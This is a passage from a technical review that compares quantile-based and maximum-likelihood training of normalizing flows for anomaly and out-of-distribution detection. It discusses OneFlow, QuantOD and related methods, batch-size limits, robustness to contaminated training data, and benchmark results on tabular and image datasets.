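Their remedy is to average the gradients of the m samples whose scores are closest to the estimated quantile. A larger m reduces the variance but introduces bias, because some of the samples lie off the boundary. On MNIST, this reached a lower loss than the original method in a tenth of the epochs. On CIFAR-10, where they retrained only the last layer, the average list had 2.88 labels with ordinary training, 2.81 with the original method and 2.51 with the averaged gradient. On a set of abdominal scans, the list had 4.82 labels with ordinary training, 6.36 with the original method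 and 4.78 with the averaged gradient. The task is classification, but these results show that a poor gradient estimate can hide the benefit of a quantile loss.

*OrderGrad* (2026), a reinforcement learning method that also weights samples by rank, shows the same trade-off for a tail average. In a one-dimensional test with a known exact answer, raising the method's parameter k brought the estimated gradient closer to that of the 20% conditional value-at-risk but made the estimate noisier.

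### How small a false alarm rate can a batch represent?

The batch size also limits how small α can be. A batch of 128 contains on average 0.13 samples from the most extreme 0.1%, so most batches contain none. With q = 0.001, QuantOD's interpolation gives 87% of the weight to the lowest log density in the batch and the rest to the second-lowest. On average, 0.8% of the population lies below the lowest of 128 samples. The loss would therefore train for a false alarm rate of nearly 1%, about nine times the intended rate.

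OneFlow's batches of 1,000 are also too small for α = 0.1%. At that batch size, the Bernstein estimator gives the farthest sample 37% of the weight, so a single anomaly can control the update. The derivation of the 8% figure assumes that nα is greater than 9, which requires a batch of more than 180 samples at α = 5% and more than 9,000 at α = 0.1%.

Even at 5%, a small batch makes the target quantile imprecise. With a batch of 128, QuantOD's quantile falls at the 5.7% level on average, and this level varies by about two percentage points from batch to batch.

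Sorting a large batch is fast. *OrderGrad* computes its rank-based quantities for around 10,000 samples in about a millisecond. Most of the computation goes into running the network on all of them. Because the gradient is sparse, a program can reduce this work by scoring a large batch without storing the intermediate results, finding the boundary samples, and computing gradients for those alone.

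Another way to get more relevant samples is to change how batches are drawn. *Constrained Classification and Ranking via Quantiles* (2018) estimates its quantile from a separate batch when the relevant examples are rare. *Superquantile-based learning* describes an algorithm that gradually learns to sample the tail more often. Both approaches must track which quantile of the full data they are estimating, because a batch rich in unusual samples has a different 95% boundary.

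A user who needs α = 0.1% can also train at 5% and then calibrate the threshold for 0.1%. The batch size then doesn't limit α, but training optimises the region's shape for 5% rather than 0.1%.

### What happens to samples beyond the boundary?

Samples well beyond the quantile have almost no weight, so moving them farther away barely changes the loss. In the Gaussian example, the 2% of samples at 10 could move to 50 or 5,000 without changing the best interval. Under maximum likelihood, the same move would increase their weight.

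This protects against contamination as long as the anomalies in each batch fit into the excluded share. Because their number varies between batches, the safe contamination level is well below α. Suppose the hidden anomalies have the lowest log densities in the training data. If they make up 2% of the data, the seventh-lowest value in a batch of 128 belongs to an anomaly in 1.5% of batches, and the update then raises that anomaly's density. At 4%, still below the nominal 5%, this happens in 25% of batches. With batches of 1,000, the update raises an anomaly's density in only about 5% of them. A larger α tolerates more contamination, as OneFlow's own contamination test also suggests.

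The Bernstein estimator needs a large batch for the same reason. With a batch of 128, it gives the farthest sample a weight of 0.15%, so that sample could still dominate the estimate if its radius were thousands of times larger than the rest. With a batch of 1,000, the weight is less than 10⁻²².

This protection against hidden anomalies can also exclude rare normal cases, because the loss treats both the same way. Suppose an aircraft engine spends 3% of its time in a rare but healthy mode. A region trained to cover 95% of the data can leave out that whole mode along with about 2% of the remaining data. The overall false alarm rate is then 5%, as intended, but every reading from the rare mode raises an alarm.

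OneFlow behaves this way in a two-dimensional test by Maziarka and colleagues. With 98% of the data in one cluster and 2% in another, it excluded the small cluster entirely, whereas the same flow trained by maximum likelihood accepted a few of its points. OneFlow also excluded the small cluster at other proportions, up to 5% of the data. Maziarka and colleagues count this as a success because they regard the small cluster as anomalous, but it would be a failure if the cluster were a rare normal mode.

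Once a rare normal group lies far beyond the boundary, quantile training makes no updates aimed at including it, so the group can return only as a side effect of updates made for other samples. The state of the network when quantile training begins can therefore influence which samples it leaves out, which is a reason to start with a loss that uses all the data.

### A window that shrinks around the quantile

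Super-level-set regression, a 2026 method by Braun and colleagues, starts this way, though it is for regression rather than OOD detection. For each input X, the model aims to predict the smallest region that contains the output Y with a chosen probability τ, so the region's boundary can vary with X.

OneFlow computes the radius R from the batch and differentiates through it. Shrinking the region therefore increases the radii of the boundary samples, which raises the loss. If training treated R as a constant while minimising log w, the samples would affect only the value of R, so nothing would oppose the shrinkage and the volume would collapse to zero. Other quantile-targeted objectives would fail in the same way if they fixed the cut-off while adjusting the network to reduce the region's volume.

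That solution is harder to use in regression because each X typically occurs only once in the data, so there is no batch of outputs for the same X to take a quantile from. Braun and colleagues instead use samples near the boundary. Such a sample's score is close to the cut-off, so they replace the cut-off with that score and minimise the volume of the region whose boundary passes through the sample. The sample now contributes to the gradient and prevents the collapse.

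Training starts with a warm-up on all samples, then uses only those whose scores fall in a window that narrows around the target quantile. When the regions are ellipsoids and training uses the logarithm of their volume, the warm-up is equivalent to fitting a Gaussian by maximum likelihood. To place the window, a second network learns the quantiles just below, at and just above τ for each X. It uses the pinball loss, which penalises overestimates and underestimates differently so that the best estimate is the desired quantile. Training alternates between updating the region and updating this network.

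Braun and colleagues prove that as the window narrows, the best solutions approach a best solution for τ itself. The proof assumes, among other things, that the scores have a positive density near the quantile and that the volume changes smoothly with the cut-off. In practice they stop narrowing the window before its width reaches zero, because at zero width a small error in the quantile network would make training target the wrong level, and the few samples inside the window would produce exploding gradients. OneFlow's Bernstein estimator also keeps a band of levels around its target, but the band's width depends on the batch size rather than a schedule.

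One test of the method fitted ellipsoidal regions with a target coverage of 60% to synthetic data with two-dimensional Gaussian noise and 10% outliers. The trained regions followed the main group of data and ignored the outliers. In a related test with 5% outliers and a target of 70%, a Gaussian fitted by maximum likelihood was severely distorted, while the ellipse from the shrinking window was not. Both tests leave a wide margin, because the region may exclude 40% or 30% of the data, several times the share of outliers. They don't show how the method would perform with 4% contamination and a target of 95%, where the margin is one percentage point.

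Another experiment compares the window with a plain batch quantile and a tail average. The model is trained to predict a centre for each X that minimises the median distance to Y. The tail average did poorly because the noise was asymmetric and distant samples dominated its loss. The plain batch quantile worked well when the true curve was smooth, but when the curve had a jump, the quantile loss's gradient vanished where the model's errors were largest.

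The jump affects a quarter of the inputs. If the errors there are all larger than those elsewhere, the batch median falls among the other three quarters, so the samples beyond the jump never influence the update. The shrinking window avoids this by using a separate quantile for each X. Braun and colleagues caution that the two alternatives were not designed for this task.

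## Does OneFlow beat the same flow trained by maximum likelihood?

OneFlow usually beats the same flow trained by maximum likelihood when the training data are clean, though often by a small margin. It does worse on average on a benchmark whose training data include the anomalies. Almost all the evidence comes from Maziarka and colleagues, who compared OneFlow with the baseline LL-Flow, using the same NICE network, learning rate, batch size and number of epochs and changing only the loss. LL-Flow maximises the average log density, while OneFlow minimises the volume of the region that holds 95% of the data. They also tried both losses on a general flow, whose Jacobian determinant varies between inputs, and called these versions LL-Flow-Gen and OneFlow-Gen.

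LL-Flow's latent ball is also meant to cover 95% of the data, so the comparison tests the shape of the accepted region rather than the threshold. Most of the results don't depend on this ball, because they are AUROCs or, on the first two datasets, F1 scores with a threshold taken from the test data.

### Thyroid and KDDCUP

Thyroid has 3,772 patient records with six features each, and the anomalies are the 2.5% of patients with an overactive thyroid. KDDCUP has 494,021 network connections with 125 features each. Attacks make up 80% of the connections, so they count as the normal data and ordinary connections count as the anomalies.

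Maziarka and colleagues follow the test procedure from Wang, Sun and Yu's *Multivariate Triangular Quantile Maps for Novelty Detection*, in which the detector flags as many test inputs as there are anomalies. The number of false alarms then equals the number of missed anomalies, so F1 equals the share of anomalies found. A real user wouldn't know how many anomalies there are, but the procedure still tests how well the detector ranks anomalies above normal inputs.

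The same procedure gives scores for two other methods. Wang and colleagues trained a sum-of-squares flow, which builds its map from increasing polynomials, by maximum likelihood. Sendera and colleagues, the same six researchers who wrote OneFlow, trained FlowSVDD on a NICE network of the same size as OneFlow's. These are the F1 scores:

| Loss | Flow | Thyroid | KDDCUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood (LL-Flow) | NICE | 0.699 | 0.665 |
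| Penalised sphere (FlowSVDD) | NICE | 0.710 | 0.903 |
| Quantile (OneFlow) | NICE | 0.763 | 0.970 |
| Maximum likelihood (LL-Flow-Gen) | General | 0.688 | 0.927 |
| Quantile (OneFlow-Gen) | General | 0.710 | 0.971 |
| Maximum likelihood (Wang and colleagues) | Sum-of-squares | 0.731 | 0.962 |

On Thyroid, OneFlow's score corresponds to finding 71 of the 93 anomalies, and LL-Flow's to finding 65. Maziarka and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary across repeated runs of this test, so the difference of six anomalies could be due to chance.

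The gap on KDDCUP is too large for that, since LL-Flow missed about a third of the anomalies and OneFlow only 3%. But NICE trained by likelihood is an unusually weak baseline here. A general flow trained by likelihood reaches an F1 score of 0.927, and the sum-of-squares flow reaches 0.962. The quantile loss adds 0.305 to the F1 score with NICE but only 0.044 with the general flow.

*On the Universality of Volume-Preserving and Coupling-Based Normalizing Flows* (2024) proves that, for some continuous distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence stays above a positive bound for every flow with a constant determinant, such as NICE. Maximum likelihood minimises this divergence, whereas OneFlow only has to find the right region, which a constant determinant restricts much less. This helps to explain why using NICE for both losses puts LL-Flow at a disadvantage. Someone training by likelihood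 would probably pick a more flexible flow, so LL-Flow-Gen is the more useful baseline on KDDCUP.

FlowSVDD averages over the coverage levels from 95% to 100%, while OneFlow uses the 95% level alone. On KDDCUP, FlowSVDD achieves about three quarters of OneFlow's improvement over LL-Flow, so most of the benefit there comes from ignoring the levels below 95%. OneFlow did better than FlowSVDD on both KDDCUP and Thyroid, though by only five anomalies on Thyroid.

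### Ten digits and ten kinds of clothing

In the image tests, each of the ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST serves in turn as the normal data, and the anomalies come from the other nine. The metric is AUROC, averaged over the ten cases.

On MNIST, OneFlow averaged 0.964 and LL-Flow 0.953. OneFlow's lead was small, but it held on all ten digits, and OneFlow-Gen also beat LL-Flow-Gen on all ten. This consistency makes MNIST the best evidence for the quantile loss in these experiments. The largest difference between the NICE versions, 0.029, was on the digit 8, which was the hardest for both. The anomalies hardest for OneFlow to distinguish from 8s were 1s.

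The gap on Fashion-MNIST looks larger, at 0.922 against 0.887, but most of it comes from a single class:

| Normal class | LL-Flow | OneFlow | LL-Flow-Gen | OneFlow-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pullovers | 0.614 | 0.893 | 0.876 | 0.894 |
| Coats | 0.841 | 0.903 | 0.582 | 0.903 |
| Mean of the other eight | 0.926 | 0.927 | 0.922 | 0.927 |

Without pullovers, the gap between OneFlow and LL-Flow falls from 0.035 to 0.008. Without coats as well, it is 0.001.

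Each likelihood-trained flow did very badly on one class, LL-Flow on pullovers and LL-Flow-Gen on coats. Likelihood training can handle both classes, since the flow of Wang and colleagues scored 0.899 on pullovers and 0.922 on coats. The failures may be bad training runs, which repeated runs would have revealed. Flows can vary that much between runs. When Abu Zaid and colleagues trained U-Flow three times on images of macaroni from the VisA defect benchmark, its AUROC had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. With additive coupling, the kind NICE uses, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points, so instability is a better explanation for LL-Flow-Gen than for LL-Flow.

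Training length may also favour OneFlow. Both flows trained for 1,000 epochs, which suits OneFlow, but LL-Flow might have performed best earlier in training, as other likelihood-trained flows did.

Another test used the whole Fashion-MNIST training set as normal data and handwritten digits from MNIST as the anomalies. OneFlow flagged 92.47% of the digits and LL-Flow 89.59%. When the datasets swapped roles, both flows were almost perfect. This experiment is the closest Maziarka and colleagues come to measuring FPR95, the metric that a loss targeting the 95% boundary should improve most. But they don't give the share of Fashion-MNIST test images that each flow flagged. If LL-Flow flagged fewer than OneFlow, part of the difference in flagged digits comes from the threshold.

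Maziarka and colleagues also point out that OneFlow places the digits much farther from the latent centre than LL-Flow does. This is weak evidence of better separation, because the scale of the latent space cancels out of OneFlow's loss.

### A likelihood baseline that scores higher

Wang and colleagues' flow beats OneFlow on both image datasets, with an average AUROC of 0.973 on MNIST and 0.928 on Fashion-MNIST. An autoencoder compresses each image from 784 pixels to 64 numbers, and the flow models these numbers instead of the pixels. Training minimises the flow's negative log-likelihood together with the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

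The models differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of the loss, but it does show that other design choices can matter more. When Wang and colleagues fixed the weight of the reconstruction error at different values, AUROC on MNIST ranged from 0.939 to 0.973, a spread about three times the gap between OneFlow and LL-Flow. A one-class support vector machine on raw pixels also did well, with an AUROC of 0.960 on MNIST and 0.928 on Fashion-MNIST.

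They train by ordinary maximum likelihood on the compressed data and use the quantiles in their paper's title only to score inputs. In one dimension, a quantile function turns a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 into a sample from the distribution. A triangular quantile map Q does the same for points drawn uniformly from a unit cube. Its first output depends only on the first coordinate, its second on the first two, and so on, and each output increases with its own coordinate. Running the map backwards turns an input into a list of percentiles. With two features, the first number is the percentile of the first feature, and the second is the percentile of the second feature among inputs with the same value of the first feature.

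The same trained map provides two kinds of score. The density score is the negative log-likelihood. The quantile score is the distance of the percentiles Q⁻¹(z) from the centre of the cube, where every percentile is ½. Wang and colleagues try three ways to measure this distance. One takes the largest deviation in any coordinate, so the accepted region is a smaller cube with sides of length

$$(1-\alpha)^{1/m}$$

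in m dimensions. If the map is correct, the false alarm rate is exactly α. For α = 5% and m = 64, the side is 0.9992, so the detector flags an input when any of its 64 percentiles is within 0.04 percentage points of 0% or 100%. They count this control of false alarms as an advantage over the density score, whose threshold is hard to guess. Calibration on held-out data removes most of that advantage.

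For a one-dimensional distribution that is symmetric with a single peak, Wang and colleagues prove that the quantile and density scores give the same ROC curve. With two peaks, the quantile score can rank anomalies between the peaks as fairly normal. In one example, 70% of the normal data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, 30% follow a Gaussian with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, and the anomalies lie around 5. The value 5 is at the 70th percentile, so the quantile score ranks it as more normal than 61% of the normal data, while the density score ranks it as more anomalous than about 99% of them.

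A ring causes the same problem in two dimensions. If the normal data are uniform between the circles of radius 1 and 2, the density is zero in the hole, and any cut-off between zero and the density of the ring separates the hole from the ring. But the centre of the hole maps to the centre of the unit square, so it gets the most normal quantile score possible.

The density score also did better in most of the experiments. On MNIST it reached an AUROC of 0.973, compared with 0.970 for the best quantile score and 0.953 for the largest-deviation score. On KDDCUP the two kinds of score tied. The largest-deviation score did better on Thyroid, but only by 70 anomalies to 68.

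### Smaller regions in two dimensions

Two-dimensional data make it possible to measure the accepted regions directly. Maziarka and colleagues did this for five datasets:

| Dataset | Area, LL-Flow | Area, OneFlow | Boundary length, LL-Flow | Boundary length, OneFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two moons | 41.5 | 31.4 | 84.0 | 65.4 |
| Big uniform | 184.4 | 182.7 | 68.1 | 52.0 |
| Two blobs | 21.1 | 16.7 | 36.9 | 26.7 |
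| Doughnut | 5.4 | 4.3 | 27.2 | 7.5 |
| Diverse blobs (98% and 2%) | 25.8 | 25.7 | 26.7 | 19.8 |

OneFlow's region is smaller than the maximum-likelihood flow's on all five datasets, by 20% to 25% on three and by less than 1% on the other two. This partly confirms that the training works, because OneFlow minimises area. The OneFlow paper also doesn't report the share of fresh data that falls inside each region, and a region can be smaller because it covers less. Braun and colleagues found a similar effect with a simpler model. For a target coverage of 30%, the ellipse from their volume-minimising method was significantly smaller than the one from a Gaussian fitted by maximum likelihood.

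In the two-blobs dataset, the normal data form separate groups, so each flow's region needs a bridge between them. OneFlow's loss directly counts the bridge's area, so it favours a thin one.

On the diverse blobs, only OneFlow leaves out the whole small cluster, but LL-Flow's region is only 0.6% larger than OneFlow's. For the single Gaussian fitted to a similar mixture, the corresponding difference was 27%. A flexible flow appears to avoid most of the distortion that a small cluster causes in a simple model, at least in two dimensions.

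The doughnut is harder because a ball has no hole, and an invertible continuous map cannot create one. A flow must either fill the hole or bend the ball around it into a ring with a gap. Training pushes LL-Flow to exclude the centre, which gives its region a long, jagged boundary. OneFlow fills the hole and excludes points on the outer edge of the ring instead. Its region is almost a perfect disc, with an area of 4.316 and a boundary 7.48 long, compared with 7.36 for a disc of the same area. OneFlow would therefore accept an anomaly in the middle of the doughnut.

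Maziarka and colleagues consider the shorter boundary an advantage, by analogy with classifiers, which tend to generalise better when their boundaries are simple. That may hold for noise around the outer edge, but a shorter boundary doesn't help detect an anomaly in the hole. OneFlow's loss has no term for boundary length, so the short boundary is a side effect of minimising the area with this network.

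### When the training data include the anomalies

OneFlow does much worse on the PIDForest benchmark, a set of eight tabular datasets named after a tree-based detector. Each method trains on a whole dataset, including the anomalies, and then scores the same data. Maziarka and colleagues ran each flow three times and computed two metrics. One is F1, for which every method flags the 5% of inputs it scores as most anomalous.

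| Dataset | AUROC, LL-Flow | AUROC, OneFlow | F1, LL-Flow | F1, OneFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid | 0.848 | 0.605 | 0.299 | 0.269 |
| Mammography | 0.856 | 0.710 | 0.190 | 0.188 |
| Musk | 0.968 | 0.688 | 0.531 | 0.278 |
| smtp | 0.878 | 0.857 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Seismic | 0.705 | 0.709 | 0.140 | 0.164 |
| Vowels | 0.837 | 0.846 | 0.284 | 0.298 |
| http | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| Satimage | 0.911 | 0.997 | 0.145 | 0.381 |
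| Mean | 0.874 | 0.801 | 0.218 | 0.217 |

OneFlow and LL-Flow each have the higher AUROC on four datasets, but three of OneFlow's wins are by less than 0.01, while it loses by 0.15 to 0.28 on Thyroid, Mammography and Musk. OneFlow's results on Thyroid also varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.147 compared with 0.012 for LL-Flow. The general flows split the datasets in the same way, with a mean AUROC of 0.871 for LL-Flow-Gen and 0.843 for OneFlow-Gen.

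The F1 scores are much closer. OneFlow scores higher on three datasets and lower on three, and the means are almost equal. (The ties on http and smtp are weak evidence, because anomalies there are so rare that nearly all flagged inputs are false alarms.) This pattern fits a loss that trains only one boundary and does little to constrain the ranking elsewhere.

Mammography is the clearest case. About 2.3% of its inputs are anomalies, so an F1 of 0.19 means that each flow finds roughly 30% of them. The AUROC scores imply that the anomalies LL-Flow misses still outrank about 80% of the normal data on average, while those OneFlow misses outrank about 60%, only a little better than chance. A user who stays at the 5% threshold would hardly notice the difference, but one who accepted more false alarms to catch more anomalies would do better with LL-Flow. On Musk, OneFlow's F1 is also only about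 half of LL-Flow's, so this explanation doesn't fit.

Maziarka and colleagues emphasise that OneFlow or OneFlow-Gen has a higher F1 score than two tree-based detectors, PIDForest and the isolation forest, on four of the eight datasets. This count uses the better OneFlow version on each dataset. On Thyroid, the margin is 0.001, far less than the variation between runs.

Contamination doesn't easily explain why OneFlow loses to LL-Flow here. It should hurt LL-Flow more, since OneFlow nearly ignores samples far beyond its boundary.

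It may well have done so. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, trained NICE by maximum likelihood on clean normal data, including datasets with the same names as seven of these eight. The isolation forest, which appears in both studies, provides a rough check that the datasets are comparable. Its AUROC on Thyroid is 0.819 in the PIDForest benchmark and 0.989 in the newer study, which suggests two different versions of that dataset. On the other six datasets, its scores differ by at most 0.05. These are the mean AUROCs on those six:

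| Method | PIDForest benchmark, anomalies in training | Kim and colleagues, clean training data |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.916 | 0.924 |
| NICE, maximum likelihood | 0.907 | 0.963 |
| OneFlow | 0.849 | not tested |

With clean data, the likelihood-trained NICE scored 0.997 on Satimage, the same as OneFlow on the contaminated data, and 0.985 on Vowels, well above OneFlow's 0.846. Kim and colleagues also used different network settings and feature scaling, so clean data may not account for the whole improvement. They didn't test OneFlow, and neither did Abu Zaid and colleagues, who describe it as a related method. The comparison with LL-Flow still lacks independent replication.

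Maziarka and colleagues also directly tested how contaminated training data affects anomaly detection on images. They replaced 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data with anomalies, kept the test sets the same, and trained OneFlow with α set to 1%, 5% or 10%. For every α, AUROC fell slightly as contamination rose, but OneFlow performed better under heavy contamination with a larger α. It beat LL-Flow in almost every setting and lost only on Fashion-MNIST with 10% contamination.

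These results seem to contradict the PIDForest benchmark, but the two tests use different data, and the image models score new images while the flows in the PIDForest benchmark score the anomalies they trained on. The image test also reports only AUROC, on two datasets where OneFlow was already ahead without contamination. It shows that OneFlow keeps its lead when the training data contains anomalies, but not that it would gain a lead on datasets such as Mammography.

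The best α also depended on the data. With less than 1% contamination, α = 1% worked better than α = 10% on MNIST, where images of the same digit are quite similar. Maziarka and colleagues suggest that on Fashion-MNIST, where each class is more varied, the region for α = 1% is too loose and lets in too many anomalies. They recommend a large α for difficult or contaminated data and a small one otherwise. So α affects ranking quality as well as the false alarm rate, and a user without labelled anomalies cannot tune it directly.

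### RealNVP and Glow make OneFlow worse

OneFlow's success also depends on the network. Maziarka and colleagues replaced NICE with two more flexible flows and measured the average AUROC again:

| Flow trained with OneFlow's loss | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| NICE | 0.964 | 0.922 |
| Glow | 0.895 | 0.775 |
| RealNVP | 0.683 | 0.769 |

With RealNVP, the AUROC was 0.523 for the digit 2, barely better than guessing, but 0.997 for the digit 1. Maziarka and colleagues suggest that the two flows are too complex for these datasets. A variable determinant alone can't explain the poor results, because OneFlow-Gen also has one and matches NICE on both datasets.

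Another possible cause is OneFlow's volume estimate for general flows, which is unreliable in 784 dimensions. Training can lower the estimate without shrinking the region, and a more flexible flow gives training more ways to do this.

RealNVP and Glow may also be worse detectors whatever the loss. Kim and colleagues found that NICE outperformed RealNVP on all their overall metrics for tabular data when both were trained by maximum likelihood. Maziarka and colleagues didn't train RealNVP and Glow by maximum likelihood on the same images, so their test can't show whether the weakness comes from the loss or the networks.

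## Does quantile training help on the features of an image classifier or on sensor data?

QuantOD does well on image features, and GDFlow does well with the same loss on sensor recordings from electric cars. The quantile loss's contribution is less certain, because QuantOD's results vary greatly with the choice of flow and classifier, and GDFlow without the quantile loss seems to have failed to train on three of the four datasets in its ablation test.

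### QuantOD on CIFAR-10

The main test in *Quantile-Based Maximum Likelihood Training for Outlier Detection* uses CIFAR-10 images as the normal data. A 40-layer WideResNet classifier turns each image into 128 features. A Glow flow with eight coupling blocks then learns the density of these features, using the loss with q = 0.05. The flow models all ten classes as one distribution and doesn't use their labels.

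The outliers come from six datasets. Textures contains close-ups of surfaces, SVHN contains house numbers, and the other four (Places365, iSUN, and a cropped and a resized version of LSUN) contain scenes.

Two of the rival methods matter most here. Energy combines the classifier's raw outputs for all classes into one score. Mahalanobis fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and scores an image by its distance from the nearest one. On average, QuantOD has an FPR95 of 17.17%, compared with 33.01% for Energy and 37.08% for Mahalanobis. Its AUROC is 96.19%, compared with 91.88% and 93.27%. The lead over Mahalanobis varies widely between datasets:

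| Outliers | FPR95, Mahalanobis | FPR95, QuantOD | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, QuantOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 15.00% | 12.85% | 97.33% | 97.27% |
| SVHN | 12.89% | 9.39% | 97.62% | 97.94% |
| Places365 | 68.57% | 36.75% | 84.61% | 91.04% |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.22% | 7.49% | 94.15% | 98.42% |
| LSUN, resized | 42.62% | 19.05% | 93.23% | 96.08% |
| iSUN | 44.18% | 17.50% | 92.66% | 96.39% |

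The four sets of scenes account for 95% of the difference in average FPR95. On Textures and SVHN the two methods are close.

QuantOD's figures are averages over three random seeds, with no measure of spread. The figures for the other methods come from earlier papers, which used a different training run of the classifier. The two runs have nearly the same accuracy (94.68% for QuantOD's and 94.84% for the other), but their features may not be equally useful. The flow adds little computation. Scoring an outlier dataset took 11 seconds on average, compared with 10 for Energy and 59 for Mahalanobis.

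QuantOD's advantage is smaller when the normal data come from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Its FPR95 is 67.90%, compared with 73.60% for Energy, so it still accepts about two thirds of the outliers. Its AUROC is 82.32%, compared with 79.56% for Energy. Mahalanobis, which uses the class labels, does better than QuantOD here, so on this dataset the labels helped more than the flow and the quantile loss combined. The paper explains that measuring the distance to each class separately works better when there are many classes. A single flow has to fit 100 clusters with one deformed Gaussian, which leaves regions of fairly high density between them. The paper suggests giving the flow the class labels as future work.

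### How much comes from the loss?

Mahalanobis and QuantOD differ in the model, the use of labels and the loss, so the table above doesn't show the effect of the loss alone. The direct test compares the same flow trained with the mean loss and with several values of q, using FPR95 and AUROC on each of the six outlier sets. The results appear only as a plot. According to the accompanying text, q = 0.05 "generally" outperforms the mean, but the text doesn't give the size of the gain or name any outlier set on which the mean did as well.

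Training length also matters for this test. If the runs in the plot lasted the standard 50 epochs, the plot may show the mean loss's performance well after its peak, which came after only a few epochs on iSUN.

The tests of different flows do come with numbers. All of them use the quantile loss with q = 0.05, and the results are averages over the six outlier sets:

| Flow | Volume change | FPR95 | AUROC |
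|---|---|---|---|
| NICE | Same for every input | 27.68% | 94.63% |
| RealNVP | Varies | 20.18% | 95.91% |
| GIN | Same for every input | 18.45% | 96.30% |
| Glow | Varies | 17.17% | 96.19% |

Replacing Glow with NICE raises FPR95 by 10.5 percentage points and shrinks the lead over Energy from 15.8 points to 5.3. The size of the flow matters less, since Glow's FPR95 stays between 17.0% and 19.8% with two to sixteen coupling blocks and with smaller or larger networks inside them.

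GIN resembles RealNVP, but its scaling factors cancel out, so it preserves volume. This makes it useful for comparing QuantOD with OneFlow, because their losses favour the same region when a flow preserves volume. GIN nearly matches Glow, so a constant determinant can't be the main reason for NICE's poor result. A more likely reason is that NICE's additive layers can shift features but can't stretch them differently for different inputs.

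The ranking also reverses what Maziarka and colleagues found with OneFlow on image pixels, where NICE did far better than Glow and RealNVP. The reversal fits the suspicion that OneFlow's volume estimate for general flows was part of the problem, since QuantOD doesn't need one. But the data could also explain the reversal, because 128 classifier features are very different from 784 pixels.

Flows improved on Gaussian models of classifier features before anyone combined flows with a quantile loss. Zisselman (2020), in *Deep Residual Flow for Out of Distribution Detection*, started from a Gaussian and trained a flow to learn how the features depart from it. This beat the best Gaussian-based detector of the time on several image datasets, with both ResNet and DenseNet classifiers. Cook and colleagues trained by maximum likelihood for a single epoch and reached an AUROC of 98.2% with ImageNet-1k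 as the normal data and Textures as the outliers, 7.8% above the previous best. So some of QuantOD's lead over Mahalanobis probably comes from replacing the Gaussians with a flow, and a flow trained by likelihood might have achieved that part too.

### The classifier matters at least as much

QuantOD's results depend even more on the features. With SVHN as the outliers, FPR95 rises from 9.39% on the 128 features of the WideResNet to 31.01% on the 512 features of a ResNet18, and AUROC falls from 97.94% to 94.85%, even though the ResNet18 is slightly more accurate as a classifier.

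The paper attributes the drop to the number of dimensions, since data become sparser as dimensions are added. But the two classifiers also differ in other ways, and the flow kept the settings from the 128-dimensional experiments. Cook and colleagues' slightly better result on SVHN also came from 512 ResNet18 features, scaled to unit length, so 512 dimensions alone are not an obstacle.

Other detectors are just as sensitive. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also tests Mahalanobis with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. Its AUROC is 91.18% on SVHN and 92.69% on Textures, compared with 97.62% and 97.33% in QuantOD's table. On SVHN, the same detector therefore differs by 6.4 points between two papers, more than twice QuantOD's average lead over it. (AUROC is the safer metric for comparisons like this, because benchmarks don't all count the same class as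 positive when they compute FPR95.)

*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) tested a range of large pretrained vision models and found that the performance of Mahalanobis detectors depends strongly on the features. It also introduced a method that rescales the length of each feature vector without changing its direction. The method sets the amount of rescaling using only normal data, and it improved on fixed normalisation in most settings.

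*MahaVar* (2026) describes two refinements of the original Mahalanobis method. One compares the distance to the nearest class with the distance to the data as a whole, which helps with outliers close to the normal classes. The other, by Müller and Hein, scales the features to unit length so that they fit the Gaussian assumption better. QuantOD's tables include neither, so they don't show whether QuantOD would still outperform a refined version of Mahalanobis, its simplest competitor.

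### A favourable threshold and distant outliers

Setting q = 0.05 suits the main metric, FPR95, because both the loss and the metric concern the boundary that accepts 95% of normal data. The test is fair for a user who wants a false alarm rate of 5%. The paper reports no miss rates at other thresholds, so it doesn't show how well a detector trained for 5% works at 1%.

AUROC covers all thresholds, so it helps show whether the improvement is confined to the 95% boundary. Compared with Energy, QuantOD cuts FPR95 by 48% and the shortfall from a perfect AUROC by 53%. Compared with Mahalanobis, the cuts are 54% and 43%. The improvement evidently extends beyond the 95% boundary. This is good for users, but it makes the boundary-focused loss a less obvious explanation for the improvement, since a flow that simply modelled the features better would improve the ranking everywhere.

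None of QuantOD's six outlier sets contains images that resemble the normal classes. OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for this task, divides outliers into near and far. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) lists the near sets for CIFAR-10 as CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which both contain everyday objects and animals. The far sets are MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365. Three of the six QuantOD sets are among these far sets, and the other three contain scenes, as Places365 does.

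Near outliers are usually harder to detect than far ones. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mahalanobis has an AUROC of 83.59% on CIFAR-100 and 84.81% on TinyImageNet, the two near sets, and between 90% and 93% on three of the four far sets. On the fourth, Places365, its AUROC is 84.90%.

Whether a better boundary helps with near outliers depends on the features. For example, CIFAR-10 has a dog class, and CIFAR-100 contains wolves. If the classifier places wolves at the edge of the dog cluster, a tighter boundary could exclude them. If it places them in the middle, where the density is high, no boundary around the normal data will exclude them.

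Better detection of far outliers doesn't guarantee better detection of near ones. In the ImageNet tests of *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), detection improved greatly on far outliers, especially Textures, but consistently worsened on SSB-hard, a set of near outliers.

### GDFlow and braking patterns

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2024) applied the quantile loss to driver assistance in *GDFlow*. They wanted an adaptive cruise control that brakes the way its driver does. To learn a driver's habits, the system has to separate typical from irregular braking in the recordings, so habitual braking is the normal data and everything else is an anomaly.

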